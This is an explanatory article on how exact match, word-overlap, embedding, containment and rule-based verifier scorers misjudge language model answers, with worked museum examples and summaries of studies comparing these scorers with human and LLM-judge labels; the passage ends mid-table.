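# Limits of automatic string and groundedness scorers for evaluating language model outputs

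## What do automatic scorers check, and what do they stand in for?

A language model is a computer program that writes text in reply to text. To find out how well a model answers questions, developers give it a test of hundreds or thousands of questions and grade its answers. An automatic scorer is a program that grades each answer, either with a number or as a pass or fail. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) defines automated evaluation as scoring "without direct human judgement of correctness for individual test items". The guide comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union.

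Most scorers that need little compute compare wording. Some check the model's answer against a reference answer (also called a "gold answer"), which the test's writers recorded as correct, by looking for an identical string or counting shared words. Others check it against a source text, a passage that the model received with the question and should base its answer on. Others look for words that express doubt. An LLM judge, a second language model that developers prompt to grade the first one's answers, needs more compute.

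The score stands in for what the developer usually wants, a careful reader's opinion on whether the answer is true and addresses the question.

### A museum's opening hours

A small invented test makes the gap between the two easier to see.

- Source text: "The museum opens at 9 am on weekdays and at 11 am on Sundays."
- Question: When does it open on Sundays?
- Reference answer: "11 am"

Four models give four answers:

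- A: "11 am"
- B: "On Sundays the museum opens at 11 am, two hours later than on weekdays."
- C: "The museum opens at 9 am on Sundays and at 11 am on weekdays."
- D: "The museum may open at 11 am on Sundays, but I am not certain."

A person can sort these in a few seconds. A and B are true, though B is wordy. C is false because it uses the same words as the passage but swaps the two times. D gives the right time but expresses doubt that the passage doesn't justify.

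### Why developers automate the grading

People can grade a small test of easy material at a few seconds per answer, but larger tests and harder material take more work. For *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*, Dücker, Kumar and colleagues (2026) hired two practising bankers to grade spreadsheets and slide decks that AI systems had produced for investment-banking tasks. The bankers independently judged 2,464 yes-or-no criteria, and a senior reviewer settled their disagreements. The budget covered only 24 of the 100 available tasks. The two bankers gave the same verdict on 92.1% of the criteria, so even expert grading is somewhat noisy.

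Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, uses earlier studies to give order-of-magnitude estimates of the cost and time needed to grade a thousand items. Human graders cost more than $1,000 and take days, an LLM judge costs $10 to $50 and takes hours, and exact match, which tests whether two strings are identical, costs about one cent and takes a few seconds.

The size of the test matters because small tests give imprecise averages. Rudd, Andrews and Tully (2025), in *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems*, use the standard formula for the number of test items:

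n = z² × m(1 − m) / ε²

Here m is the score the developer expects, ε is the margin of error, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For a model that should get about 80% right, a margin of five percentage points requires 246 questions, and a margin of one point requires about 6,150. At Commey's prices, grading the larger set costs more than $6,000 with human graders or about six cents with string comparison. A developer who wants to catch regressions has to pay this again after each change to the model or its instructions.

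Automatic scorers are also repeatable. The same program gives the same answer the same score each time, while people and LLM judges may not. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* lists speed, low cost, objectivity and reproducibility among the strengths of graders written as ordinary code. The first weakness it lists is brittleness, meaning that these graders reject valid answers in forms the programmer did not foresee. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, recommends automated tests particularly to organisations short of time, expertise or money.

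Anthropic's developer documentation goes further and recommends using many questions with slightly less reliable automatic grading over fewer questions that people grade well. This advice is sound if the scorer's mistakes are few and affect all models equally, but much less sound if the scorer makes the same mistake every time. A scorer that rejects wordy answers like B will keep rejecting them as questions are added, so the average will become more precise but the error will remain.

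### From one answer to a headline number

Turning an answer into a published figure takes several steps, and developers make a choice at each one. The scorer gives the answer a score, often between 0 and 1. The developer sets a threshold, and the verdict is a pass if the score is at or above it. The pass rate is the share of answers that pass, and it is often the only number readers see. Some developers skip the threshold and publish the mean of the raw scores.

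If five answers score 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, their mean score is 0.52 regardless of the pass threshold. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 raises the pass rate from 60% to 80% without any change in the answers.

Researchers disagree about how closely an answer must match the reference answer to count as correct. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) examines how earlier papers labeled answers as correct or as hallucinations (fluent statements that are false or made up). Several used ROUGE-L, a score for word overlap with the reference answer. Qiu and Miikkulainen accepted answers scoring above 0.3, while Chen and colleagues required more than 0.5.

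Valjakka and colleagues then collected human labels for 900 answers from three small models and searched for the thresholds that best reproduced those labels. The best thresholds were 0.03, 0.06 and 0.07, one for each model, with the lowest for the model that wrote the longest answers. Even with these thresholds, the scorer's agreement with the human labels was only 0.40 to 0.48 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Two human raters who independently labelled 300 of the answers reached 0.81.

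When a test applies several checks to one answer, the developer can add up the results and compare the total with a threshold, or require every check to pass. One of Commey's experiments gave a small model, Qwen 2.5, thirty questions to answer from supplied passages, and checked each answer for features such as a citation marker and the expected terms. Adding some generic rules to the prompt cut the number of answers that passed every check from 26 to 9 (87% to 30%), while the share of individual checks passed fell from 91% to 51%. Both measures are correct, but the decline looks larger when an answer must pass every check.

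Commey also points out that these checks are proxies. An answer can contain a citation marker and an expected word even if the cited passage does not support it. The International Network's guide describes a related danger that arises earlier, when developers decide what to test, because the decision to automate favours whatever a machine can score easily. For example, a museum's opening time is easy to test because the answer fits in a short string. A model's ability to explain the museum's admission policy to a confused visitor may matter more, but it can't be measured by checking for a short string.

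### Correctness, groundedness and certainty

Scorers can stand in for judgements about at least three properties of an answer: its correctness, its groundedness and the certainty it expresses. An answer is correct if it is true and answers the question. It is grounded if the source text supports what it states, whether or not that is true. The certainty it expresses is how sure its wording sounds, which doesn't depend on whether it is correct or grounded.

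Suppose the passage had ended after "weekdays", and a model still replied that the museum opens at 11 am on Sundays, having learned this in training. The answer would be true but ungrounded. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) tests for this by pairing each question with two versions of the context, which differ only in whether they include the key information. The model should answer when the information is present and abstain when it is missing, for instance by replying "I don't know". A correct answer when the information is missing may indicate that the model drew on memory instead of the passage.

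Correct answers that include unsupported statements are common outside the laboratory. In April 2026 the news site The Decoder reported on a test of the AI-written summaries that Google places above its search results. The start-up Oumi ran 4,326 searches for The New York Times in October and again in February, after Google had moved from its Gemini 2 model to Gemini 3. In February about nine percent of the summaries were wrong, but 56% of the correct ones made statements that the linked pages did not support, up from 37% in October. Oumi says its pipeline scored the correctness of each summary separately from the support for each sentence in the cited pages. A single combined score could have hidden that correctness improved while support got worse. Google disputes the study, saying it has "serious holes".

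If the passage is complete but out of date, and the museum has since moved its Sunday opening to noon, the answer "11 am" is grounded but false. *From Faithfulness to Correctness* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2025) accounts for this case in its training data. One group of annotators marked whether the supporting documents supported each sentence of an answer. Separate annotators, with access to web searches and reference works, judged whether the sentence was true. The two labels give four combinations, one of which covers false sentences that match a mistaken or outdated document.

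In the paper's opening example, a model is asked when the novel *1984* was written and has a document that correctly dates its publication to 1949. The model answers that Orwell wrote it in 1949, but he wrote it in 1948. A hasty check would find the answer supported because its date comes from the document, but a strict check would not, because writing a book and publishing it are different events.

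Valjakka and colleagues define the distinction formally, using the reference answer as the source. They split the answer being scored into claims, each a single checkable statement. Under the groundedness rule, an answer fails if it contains any claim that the reference does not support. Under the correctness rule, it fails only if it contains a claim that the reference contradicts, or a specific claim that is untrue. The rules agree on most simple cases but differ when a correct answer adds a true detail, as Answer B does. The reference answer "11 am" does not support the words "two hours later than on weekdays", though anyone can work them out from the source text. A groundedness scorer's result can therefore depend on which document it receives.

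An answer expresses certainty or doubt through its wording. Answer D contains hedges, which are words or phrases that express doubt about a claim ("may", "I am not certain"), but it does not abstain, because it still gives a time. Answer C is false but expresses no doubt. Many grading schemes have no separate category for answers like D. For instance, *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* sorts responses into abstentions, correct answers and wrong answers.

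Many papers call groundedness "faithfulness", but *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* (Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris, 2025) uses that word for output that is accurate, reliable and in line with "the ground truth or source material", which covers both factual accuracy and groundedness. "Hallucination" also has more than one meaning. In some datasets it refers to false statements, and in others to statements that the source does not support.

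### False passes and false fails

Once the developer has decided which property counts, a scorer can go wrong in two ways.

| | Scorer accepts | Scorer rejects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Good answer** | right verdict | false fail |
| **Bad answer** | false pass | right verdict |

If the developer wants correct answers, accepting C is a false pass and rejecting B is a false fail. D depends on the purpose of the test. Rejecting it is a false fail if only the time matters, but arguably right if the museum's visitors need a plain answer. The outdated passage shows why the developer has to choose the property being tested before calling a result a false pass or a false fail. A groundedness scorer that accepts "11 am" there is right about groundedness, but the result is a false pass if it is used to judge whether the answer is true.

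A judge's verdicts can depend heavily on which property the prompt asks it to check. Valjakka and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 grade 300 answers, 147 of which humans had labeled good and 153 bad. When the prompt asked about faithfulness to the reference answer, GPT-5.4 rejected all the bad answers and 144 of the good ones. When the prompt asked about factual correctness, it rejected only 40 good answers but accepted 17 bad ones. GPT-5.4 was the extreme case. Claude Opus 4.7, grading the same answers with the same two prompts, rejected 28 good answers with the first and 24 with the second.

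Most papers report such errors as false positives and false negatives, but they differ on which class they call positive. Valjakka and colleagues use "hallucinated" as the positive class, so a false positive is a good answer that the scorer rejects. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) follows the same convention. In *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small language models as judges, a false positive is a wrong answer that the judge accepts. A high false-positive rate can therefore mean that a scorer is harsh or lenient, depending on the paper.

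The convention for which class counts as positive also changes summary figures such as F1, which combines precision (the share of items flagged as positive that really are) with recall (the share of real positives that the scorer flags). In the banking data of Dücker and colleagues, 66.3% of the criteria were met, so a scorer that always answered "met" would be right 66.3% of the time. Its F1 would be zero if "unmet" is the positive class, as Dücker and colleagues have it, but about 0.80 if "met" is.

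## How well do exact match and word overlap measure correctness?

Exact match is the simplest test of correctness. An answer scores 1 if it is identical to a reference answer and 0 if it is not. Most programs first normalise both strings, so that trivial differences in typing don't count. Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, follow the routine of the reading-comprehension test SQuAD, which puts all letters in lower case and deletes punctuation and articles ("a", "an", "the"). If a question has several reference answers, matching any one of them is enough:

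EM = 1 if the normalised answer equals at least one normalised reference answer, otherwise 0

In the museum example, only Answer A passes. Answer C is wrong and should fail, but Answer B is correct, so its result is a false fail. Normalisation turns "11 a.m." into "11 am", so those two match, but "11am", "11:00 am" and "eleven o'clock" still fail. Normalisation can also cause a false pass if the program deletes every full stop, because "1.5" then becomes "15".

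### Partial credit for shared words

Token F1 gives partial credit to answers that don't match exactly. The program splits the normalised strings into tokens (here, words and numbers) and counts the ones they share. A token that appears twice in the answer but once in the reference counts once. Precision and recall then apply to words:

P = shared tokens / tokens in the answer

R = shared tokens / tokens in the reference answer

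F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

After normalisation, Answer B has 13 tokens and shares two of them, "11" and "am", with the reference. Its precision is 2/13, its recall is 2/2, and its F1 is 4/15, or about 0.27. Answer C also has 13 tokens and shares the same two, so it gets the same F1 even though it is false and Answer B is true.

BLEU and ROUGE-L are older measures. Researchers designed BLEU for machine translation and ROUGE for summaries, where the reference is usually at least a sentence long. BLEU looks at runs of consecutive words:

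BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(1/N)

Here p_n is the share of the answer's n-word runs that also occur in the reference, and N is usually 4. BP penalizes short answers. It equals 1 if the answer's length c is greater than the reference's length r, and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise. The usual version is undefined for answers of fewer than four words. For example, "11 am" contains no three-word runs, so p₃ is 0/0 even if the answer is perfect. Programs handle this differently. BLEU-1, which uses only single words, avoids the problem.

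ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed:

P = LCS / tokens in the answer

R = LCS / tokens in the reference answer

ROUGE-L = 2PR / (P + R)

The table scores the four museum answers, plus a fifth that is short and plainly wrong, using the same normalised tokens throughout.

| Answer | True? | Exact match | Token F1 | BLEU-1 | ROUGE-L |
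| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A ("11 am") | yes | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B (true, wordy) | yes | 0 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| C (times swapped) | no | 0 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| D (hedged) | yes | 0 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| "9 am" | no | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The wrong answer "9 am" scores higher than the correct answer B on all three overlap measures because it is short and half of its words match the reference. With a ROUGE-L threshold of 0.3, "9 am" passes and B fails.

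A fuller reference answer does not fix this. If the reference were "The museum opens at 11 am on Sundays", B and C would tie again, at 0.70 on token F1 and 0.60 on ROUGE-L. The false sentence "The museum opens at 9 am on Sundays" would score 0.86 on both, because it differs from the reference by one word in seven. All these measures give that word the same weight as "at" or "on", although it determines whether the answer is correct.

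### Comparisons with human judgement

Kamalloo and colleagues measured how much this matters on real answers. They found a very large effect, though their study is dated because the language model they tested is from 2022. They collected answers from 12 systems to 301 questions from NQ-Open, a test made of questions that people had typed into Google. Ten systems searched Wikipedia and gave a short answer from what they found. The other two were versions of the same OpenAI model, InstructGPT, answering from memory. One was given only the question ("zero-shot"), and the other was first given 64 example questions with their answers ("few-shot").

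Two human graders judged 1,490 distinct answers without knowing which system had produced them. The graders could use a search engine, and a third grader settled their 202 disagreements.

| System | Exact match | Mean token F1 | Correct by human judgement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| InstructGPT, zero-shot | 12.6% | 27.5% | 71.4% |
| InstructGPT, few-shot | 33.9% | 50.5% | 75.8% |
| DPR (search-based) | 45.9% | 52.3% | 58.8% |
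| EMDR² (search-based) | 53.2% | 62.6% | 73.1% |

The two InstructGPT entries ranked lowest of the 12 by exact match, but human graders ranked the few-shot version first. The 64 few-shot examples raised InstructGPT's exact-match score by 21 points but its human-judged accuracy by only 4, so most of the apparent improvement came from answering in the style of the reference answers.

Kamalloo and colleagues compared whole rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings order every pair of systems the same way, −1 if they order every pair the opposite way, and about 0 if they are unrelated. Against the human ranking, τ was 0.23 for exact match and 0.37 for F1. These figures are low mostly because of InstructGPT, which answers in a different style from the ten search-based systems. For those ten alone, τ for exact match is about 0.66 when recomputed from the published accuracies. Exact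 match understated the accuracy of all ten by 13 to 22 points, but it still ranked them fairly well because they answered in a similar style.

The human graders accepted 493 answers that exact match had rejected. About half reworded a reference answer, such as "Bhimrao Ramji Ambedkar" for "B. R. Ambedkar". For 20%, the question had many possible answers, and the test's writers had listed only some. Another 15% were more or less specific than the reference, such as "1960" for "July 4, 1960". About a tenth included the reference answer word for word in a longer explanation, and a scorer that checked for containment would have accepted them.

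Kamalloo and colleagues attributed 14% of the mismatches to ambiguous questions or wrong reference answers. No method of comparing strings can correct a wrong reference, such as "K'iche" for the largest ethnic group in Mexico, where the correct answer is "Mestizos".

They also tried replacing string comparison with three models. BEM was a small existing model trained on pairs of answers with human labels, while InstructGPT and GPT-4 were given the question, the reference answer and the candidate answer. These graders agreed with the human ranking much better than exact match did (τ was 0.70 for BEM and 0.75 for InstructGPT), but they missed many false statements in long answers. Human graders had rejected 86 of zero-shot InstructGPT's answers, and 47 of those contained material that no source supported. InstructGPT as a grader accepted 30 of the 47, BEM accepted 18, and GPT-4 accepted 9.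 As a result, BEM and the InstructGPT grader both ranked the zero-shot version above the few-shot version, while humans ranked the few-shot version higher.

More forgiving string patterns helped with the older systems. The reference answers in a second test were regular expressions, patterns that can cover several spellings of the same answer. Scoring by these patterns still understated accuracy by about 10 points on average, but it ranked the systems in the same order as the human graders, apart from the two versions of InstructGPT.

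Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025) found the same weakness with later models in *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*. They had eight open models answer questions about supplied passages and labelled 1,288 of the answers by hand. Averaged over the models, the correlation with the human labels was 0.22 for exact match, 0.40 for F1 with a pass threshold of 0.5, and 0.85 for the best of three LLM judges. No F1 threshold they tried closed the gap, and the most lenient, 0.3, gave a correlation of 0.45.

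The correlation for exact match could not be calculated for one of the eight models, Llama 3.1 70B, because none of its sampled answers matched a reference exactly. It often added a unit, writing "38 years" where the reference had only the number. On HotpotQA, a test whose questions require combining several facts, exact match gave Mixtral 8x7B 7.1% and the smaller Mistral 7B 14.8%. The best LLM judge gave them 84.6% and 75.5%, so a developer who relied on exact match would have picked the weaker model.

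### ROUGE and long answers

Word overlap punishes length in a way that is easy to calculate. If the reference has k tokens and the answer has n, then even an answer that contains the whole reference can score no more than

maximum F1 = 2k / (n + k)

The same ceiling applies to ROUGE-L. With a two-word reference like "11 am" and a threshold of 0.3, every answer of 12 or more tokens fails, even if it is true. With a threshold of 0.5, the limit is six tokens. This helps explain why the best ROUGE-L thresholds in the experiment by Valjakka and colleagues were as low as 0.03 to 0.07.

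*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) examines how this affects research on hallucination detectors, programs that use a model's behaviour to predict whether its answer is false. To test a detector, researchers need to know which answers are false, and many use a ROUGE-L threshold to decide. The paper sets the threshold at 0.3 and compares the resulting labels with human labels on 200 answers by the model Mistral 7B to NQ-Open questions. Three people labelled each answer.

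ROUGE and an LLM judge (GPT-4o mini) each caught 95.7% of the answers that people considered bad. But only 40.1% of the answers ROUGE rejected were bad, compared with 73.6% for the judge, so most of ROUGE's errors were good answers that it rejected. In the paper's terms, these figures are recall and precision, with a bad answer as the positive class.

These percentages come from a sample in which the researchers deliberately included many pairs on which ROUGE and the judge disagreed. One scorer must be wrong in each of those pairs, so the sample shows which scorer tends to be right when they disagree, but not how often ROUGE is wrong on ordinary answers. The same limit applies to the overall agreement with human labels, which was 0.142 for ROUGE and 0.723 for the judge.

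The paper's results on the full NQ-Open test don't have this problem, although there the comparison is with the LLM judge and not with people. They show how far a pass rate can depend on the scorer:

| Model and prompt | Passed by ROUGE | Passed by the LLM judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no examples | 24.2% | 43.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, five examples | 28.1% | 29.2% |
| Mistral 7B, no examples | 7.8% | 39.0% |
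| Mistral 7B, five examples | 20.9% | 35.8% |

Showing the models five examples of short answers raised both models' ROUGE scores, nearly tripling Mistral's, but lowered the scores the judge gave them. Llama's judge score fell partly because it refused to answer 692 times with the examples, compared with 139 times without them. Without examples, Llama led Mistral by a wide margin on ROUGE but by only about four points on the judge's scores.

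The choice of labels affects the detectors just as much. Researchers usually rate a detector by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen bad answer a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen good one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

The largest drop among the published detectors was for perplexity, which is higher when the model assigned a lower probability to its own words. On Mistral's answers to NQ-Open, perplexity's AUROC was 0.852 with ROUGE's labels but 0.584, barely better than guessing, with the judge's. The paper reports this as a 45.9% drop because it divides the difference by the lower value. Relative to the higher value, the drop is 31%.

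Two other detectors, both based on the model's internal activity, fell almost as far on the same answers. eRank dropped from 0.925 to 0.678 and Eigenscore from 0.873 to 0.669. Semantic entropy, which has the model answer several times and measures how much the meanings of its answers vary, was more stable. Its average over three tests rose from 0.751 to 0.760 on Llama's answers and fell from 0.782 to 0.712 on Mistral's.

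The detectors seem to have been measuring largely the length of answers. Counting the words in Mistral's answers gave an AUROC of 0.934 against ROUGE's labels on NQ-Open, higher than any of the published detectors. Against the judge's labels, it fell to 0.634. This was still above chance because false answers did tend to be longer, but most of the apparent success came from the ceiling described above. *The Illusion of Progress* also finds that answers of more than 100 tokens always scored below 0.3.

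The researchers also repeated sentences in Mistral's answers, which changes their length but not their content. This made hallucination detection look more successful. After four repetitions, the measured AUROC had risen from 0.852 to 0.964 on NQ-Open, and it also rose on the two other tests.

ROUGE can also pass wrong answers. In one example from the paper, the question is how many episodes are in a season of a television series. The answer "23 episodes" gets a fairly high score against the reference "24 episodes" because the two share a word, as "9 am" and "11 am" do.

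### Do other similarity measures do better?

BERTScore tries to get around the problem of paraphrase. It uses a language model to turn each token into a vector, a list of numbers that reflects the token's meaning in its context, and compares vectors by the cosine of the angle between them. Each token is matched with its most similar partner in the other text:

P = average over answer tokens of the highest cosine with any reference token

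R = average over reference tokens of the highest cosine with any answer token

BERTScore = 2PR / (P + R)

BERTScore gives credit for synonyms. But words that appear in similar contexts tend to have similar vectors, and "9" and "11" appear in very similar contexts, so there is little reason to expect a much lower score for the wrong opening time.

*The Illusion of Progress* compared BERTScore, BLEU and two other measures with the LLM judge's labels on three tests. One of these measures, SummaC, uses a model to assess whether one text supports another. On Llama's answers without examples, the AUROC was 0.878 for ROUGE, 0.782 for SummaC, 0.769 for BERTScore and 0.624 for BLEU. On Mistral's answers, the scores were 0.825, 0.778, 0.730 and 0.682 in the same order. ROUGE, which the paper mainly criticizes, therefore agreed with the judge better than the alternatives. The labels come from a model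 rather than people, so they include any errors the judge made. AUROC depends only on how a scorer ranks the answers, so the result also suggests that much of ROUGE's trouble comes from the fixed threshold. But a better threshold would not be enough, because no threshold can separate B from C.

*Beyond BLEU* (Nainia, Vignes-Lebbe and colleagues, 2025) compared automatic scores with the ratings of one biodiversity expert, who rated 100 answers about plants from 1 to 5. The correlation with the expert's accuracy ratings was 0.22 for BLEU, 0.29 for ROUGE-L and 0.32 for BERTScore. These figures probably make the measures look worse than they are, because the ratings came from a single expert and varied little, with a mean of 4.74. *Beyond BLEU* warns that high scores can conceal factual errors, but its worked examples show correct answers receiving low scores. In one, the model was asked about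 the colour of some hairs on a leaf and gave a full and correct sentence. The reference was "The hairs are white." The expert gave the answer 5 out of 5 for accuracy, and BLEU gave it 1.7 out of 100.

BERTScore values are also hard to interpret because they fall in a narrow band. In *Assessing LLM Reliability on Temporally Recent Open-Domain Questions*, Krishnappa, Das and colleagues (2026) scored four models on 11,515 questions from Reddit, using machine-written summaries of the human replies as references. All four had a mean BERTScore between 83% and 85%, while BLEU-1 stayed below 8%. They conclude that the models kept the meaning but changed the wording.

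That conclusion seems too generous. Another of their measures, a model that judges whether one text follows from another, classified 86% to 90% of the answers as neither implied by the reference nor in conflict with it. Nobody labelled the answers as right or wrong, so a BERTScore of 84% could be typical of any fluent reply on the right topic.

### Rule-based checkers as training rewards

In the last few years, researchers have also used string comparison to train models. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts many problems, a program called a rule-based checker or verifier checks each final answer against a reference, and training makes the accepted answers more likely. In mathematics, a typical checker extracts the final answer, normalises it, and tests whether it equals the reference as a string, as a number within some tolerance, or as an algebraic expression.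 When a scorer is used this way, its mistakes affect what the model learns as well as the score it gets.

Most of these mistakes are false fails. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three widely used checkers on answers from a strong reasoning model. At least 99% of the answers each checker accepted were correct. But the simplest checker, which mainly compares strings, accepted only 86% of the correct answers on average, and the two that can interpret mathematical notation accepted 92% to 93%. One correct answer they rejected was "45°", where the reference was "π/4".

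The checkers did worse on harder problem sets and with stronger models, which solve problems whose answers are more complicated to write down. On general science questions, one of the better checkers accepted only 47% of correct answers.

*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 226,000 answers that one checker had marked wrong. Two language models judged 38.5% of them correct, and a manual review of 200 of those found one mistake. The paper's abstract presents the 38.5% as a share of all the model's answers, but it is a share of the rejected answers only. The most common causes of these wrong rejections were ordinary words in the answer or the reference, followed by formatting and then notation, such as an interval in place of an inequality.

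Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that cannot change their mathematical value, so any rejection had to be an error and no grader was needed. Four checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewritten answers. Two settings of the same software library produced the lowest and third-highest figures and disagreed on half of the cases.

With the library's default setting, 93% of the failures came from whitespace and punctuation, such as a full stop after the answer. Real models don't produce these variants at the same rates, so the percentages are not estimates of how often a checker fails in practice. Many of the failures should still be easy to fix.

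Xin also found that one checker passes some wrong answers because it treats two numbers as equal if they differ by no more than 0.01% of the reference. It correctly rejects 1,001 when the reference is 1,000, but accepts 10,001 when the reference is 10,000. It accepted every off-by-one answer for references of 10,000 or more.

How much do false fails harm training? A common method has the model answer each problem several times and compares the rewards:

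advantage of an answer = (its reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If the checker rejects every answer in the group, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Early in one training run by Xu and colleagues, the checker found no correct answer for 50% of the problems, but according to the language-model labels, only 35% had no correct answer. The problems lost this way were mostly hard ones, from which the model could have learned the most.

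Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, review 58 studies of such errors and conclude that their pattern matters more than their rate. Random errors mostly slow training, while consistent ones can also lower the final result. They report that the model of Xu and colleagues scored 51.8 after training with the original checker and 54.5 with the false fails corrected. Huang and colleagues found that the average score on six mathematics tests rose from 55.0 to 57.3 when a small language model rechecked the answers the rules had rejected. Both gains are modest, which fits the idea that a strict checker delays learning more than it misdirects it.

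### Where exact match still works

Exact match works well when the right answer is short and has only one natural form, and the model keeps to the required format. Yes-or-no questions, multiple-choice letters and whole numbers are the clearest cases. Ho and colleagues left yes-or-no questions out of their study because they are not very difficult to score with exact match and F1. On MATH, a widely used set of competition problems, the checkers that Huang and colleagues tested accepted 92% to 95% of correct answers and almost no wrong ones.

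The third condition fails most often. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) measures the effect of using regular expressions to find the final answer in a model's output. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems with numerical answers, this lowered the measured accuracy of the model EuroLLM-22B by 29.7 points and its rank by eight places. Scores also fell on multiple-choice tests, where one model with 1.7 billion parameters lost between 16 and 79 points, depending on the test, while a model with 3 billion lost at most 7. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026) compares regular expressions and an LLM judge with 1,200 human labels, and relies on the judge.

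Strict answer matching has also lowered scores on a public leaderboard. In the forum thread *Re-evaluate Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct*, Open LLM Leaderboard staff explained that the model's math score was surprisingly low because the checker looked for a fixed closing sentence and ignored correct answers that did not use it. The leaderboard's host later replaced the checker and re-scored all 3,751 models ever submitted (Hugging Face, *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify*, 2025).

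A developer can catch this kind of failure by counting how often the program finds no answer in the required format for each model. If one model has many such cases and another has few, the difference in their scores is partly due to formatting. Xin recommends that anyone who publishes an accuracy figure also name the checker, its version and its settings. For tests of the checkers themselves, Xin also recommends reporting the share of inputs on which the checker returned a verdict instead of crashing or running out of time.

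## What does it show that an answer contains the right string?

Containment passes an answer if the reference answer appears anywhere in it. Museum answer B, which exact match rejected, passes. But the scorer doesn't check the rest of the answer, so an answer can pass even if the rest of it contradicts the reference.

### Variants of the test

The simplest variant is substring match, which looks for the same characters in the same order. It is built into Inspect, a toolkit for testing language models from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), and UK AISI's *Standard Scorers* lists it as "includes". The code printed in UK AISI's *custom scorers* ignores capitalisation by default but does not check where words begin and end. The answer "11 am" would therefore pass if the reference were "1 am", and "I don't know" would pass if the reference were "no", because "know" contains "no".

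Whole-word match prevents these accidents by requiring the reference to appear as a complete word or phrase. *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting* (2026) uses whole-word match as its main lenient measure and treats substring match as too permissive to support its main claim.

Three further variants each remove a different kind of false fail:

- Matching in either direction also passes an answer that appears inside the reference, such as "Curie" for "Marie Curie". It can pass fragments too, such as "am" for "11 am".
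- Matching against a list of aliases passes an answer that contains any of several accepted names, such as "JFK" for "John F. Kennedy". It only helps with names that the test's writers thought to include.
- Token recall is the share of the reference's words that occur in the answer, in any order. "May 1, 2010" does not contain the string "1 May 2010", but its token recall is 1.

Token recall can also give a full score to an answer that has the right words in unrelated places. If the reference answer is "11 am", then "It opens at 9 am and has 11 galleries" gets a full score because it contains both "11" and "am".

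Inspect also has a "match" scorer, which by default accepts the reference only at the end of the answer. The table applies it and three of the other variants to the museum answers and three short extra answers.

| Answer | True? | Substring | At the end | Whole words, either direction | Token recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A ("11 am") | yes | pass | pass | pass | 1 |
| B (true, wordy) | yes | pass | fail | pass | 1 |
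| C (times swapped) | no | pass | fail | pass | 1 |
| D (hedged) | yes | pass | fail | pass | 1 |
| "11" | yes | fail | fail | pass | 0.5 |
| "9 am" | no | fail | fail | fail | 0.5 |
| "9 am, not 11 am" | no | pass | pass | pass | 1 |

None of these columns separates the true answers from the false ones. Checking only the end of the answer correctly rejects C, but only because C happens to end with "weekdays". It also rejects B and D, and it accepts "9 am, not 11 am".

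The choice of substring-matching variant can change the gap between two systems. *Beyond Math and Code* (2026) tests a small Llama model before and after training with a method called CorVer. On 35,821 questions, the original model scored 37.7% and the trained one 46.0% when either string could contain the other. When the answer had to contain the reference, the original lost 1.5 points and the trained model only 0.3, which widened the gap from 8.3 points to 9.5. The original had given 457 answers that passed only because they appeared inside a reference, compared with 132 for the trained model.

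### The case for token recall

Adlakha and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering*, tested these measures on answers from four models (Flan-T5, Alpaca, GPT-3.5 and Llama-2). Each model answered 100 questions from each of three tests, using retrieved passages that always included the one with the answer. Two graduate students labelled each of the 1,200 answers, and a third label settled any disagreement. The final labels were 961 correct and 239 wrong.

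Exact match rejected 78% of the correct answers and accepted one wrong answer. Token recall averaged 0.85 on correct answers and 0.23 on wrong ones. The table shows how well each scorer agreed with the human labels on two measures of rank correlation, where 100 is perfect agreement.

| Scorer | Spearman's ρ | Kendall's τ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact match | 27 | 27 |
| Token F1 | 47 | 40 |
| Containment | 53 | 53 |
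| Token recall | 60 | 56 |
| GPT-4 as a judge | 67 | 67 |

Token recall did best among the measures that only compare words, though its lead over containment depends on the choice of correlation measure. It also beat BERTScore and the trained model BEM. Token recall improves on F1 mostly for wordy answers. Among 448 correct answers with an F1 of 0.3 or less, 61% were more elaborate than the reference. Another 11% answered open-ended questions such as "what was the watergate scandal?", where a correct reply need not share many words with the reference.

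Adlakha and colleagues then scored the models on all 3,610 questions in their version of Natural Questions, the test NQ-Open is based on. They added FiD, an older system trained to imitate the test's short reference answers.

| System | Exact match | Token F1 | Token recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FiD | 46.6 | 53.9 | 54.5 |
| Flan-T5 | 41.2 | 50.6 | 54.0 |
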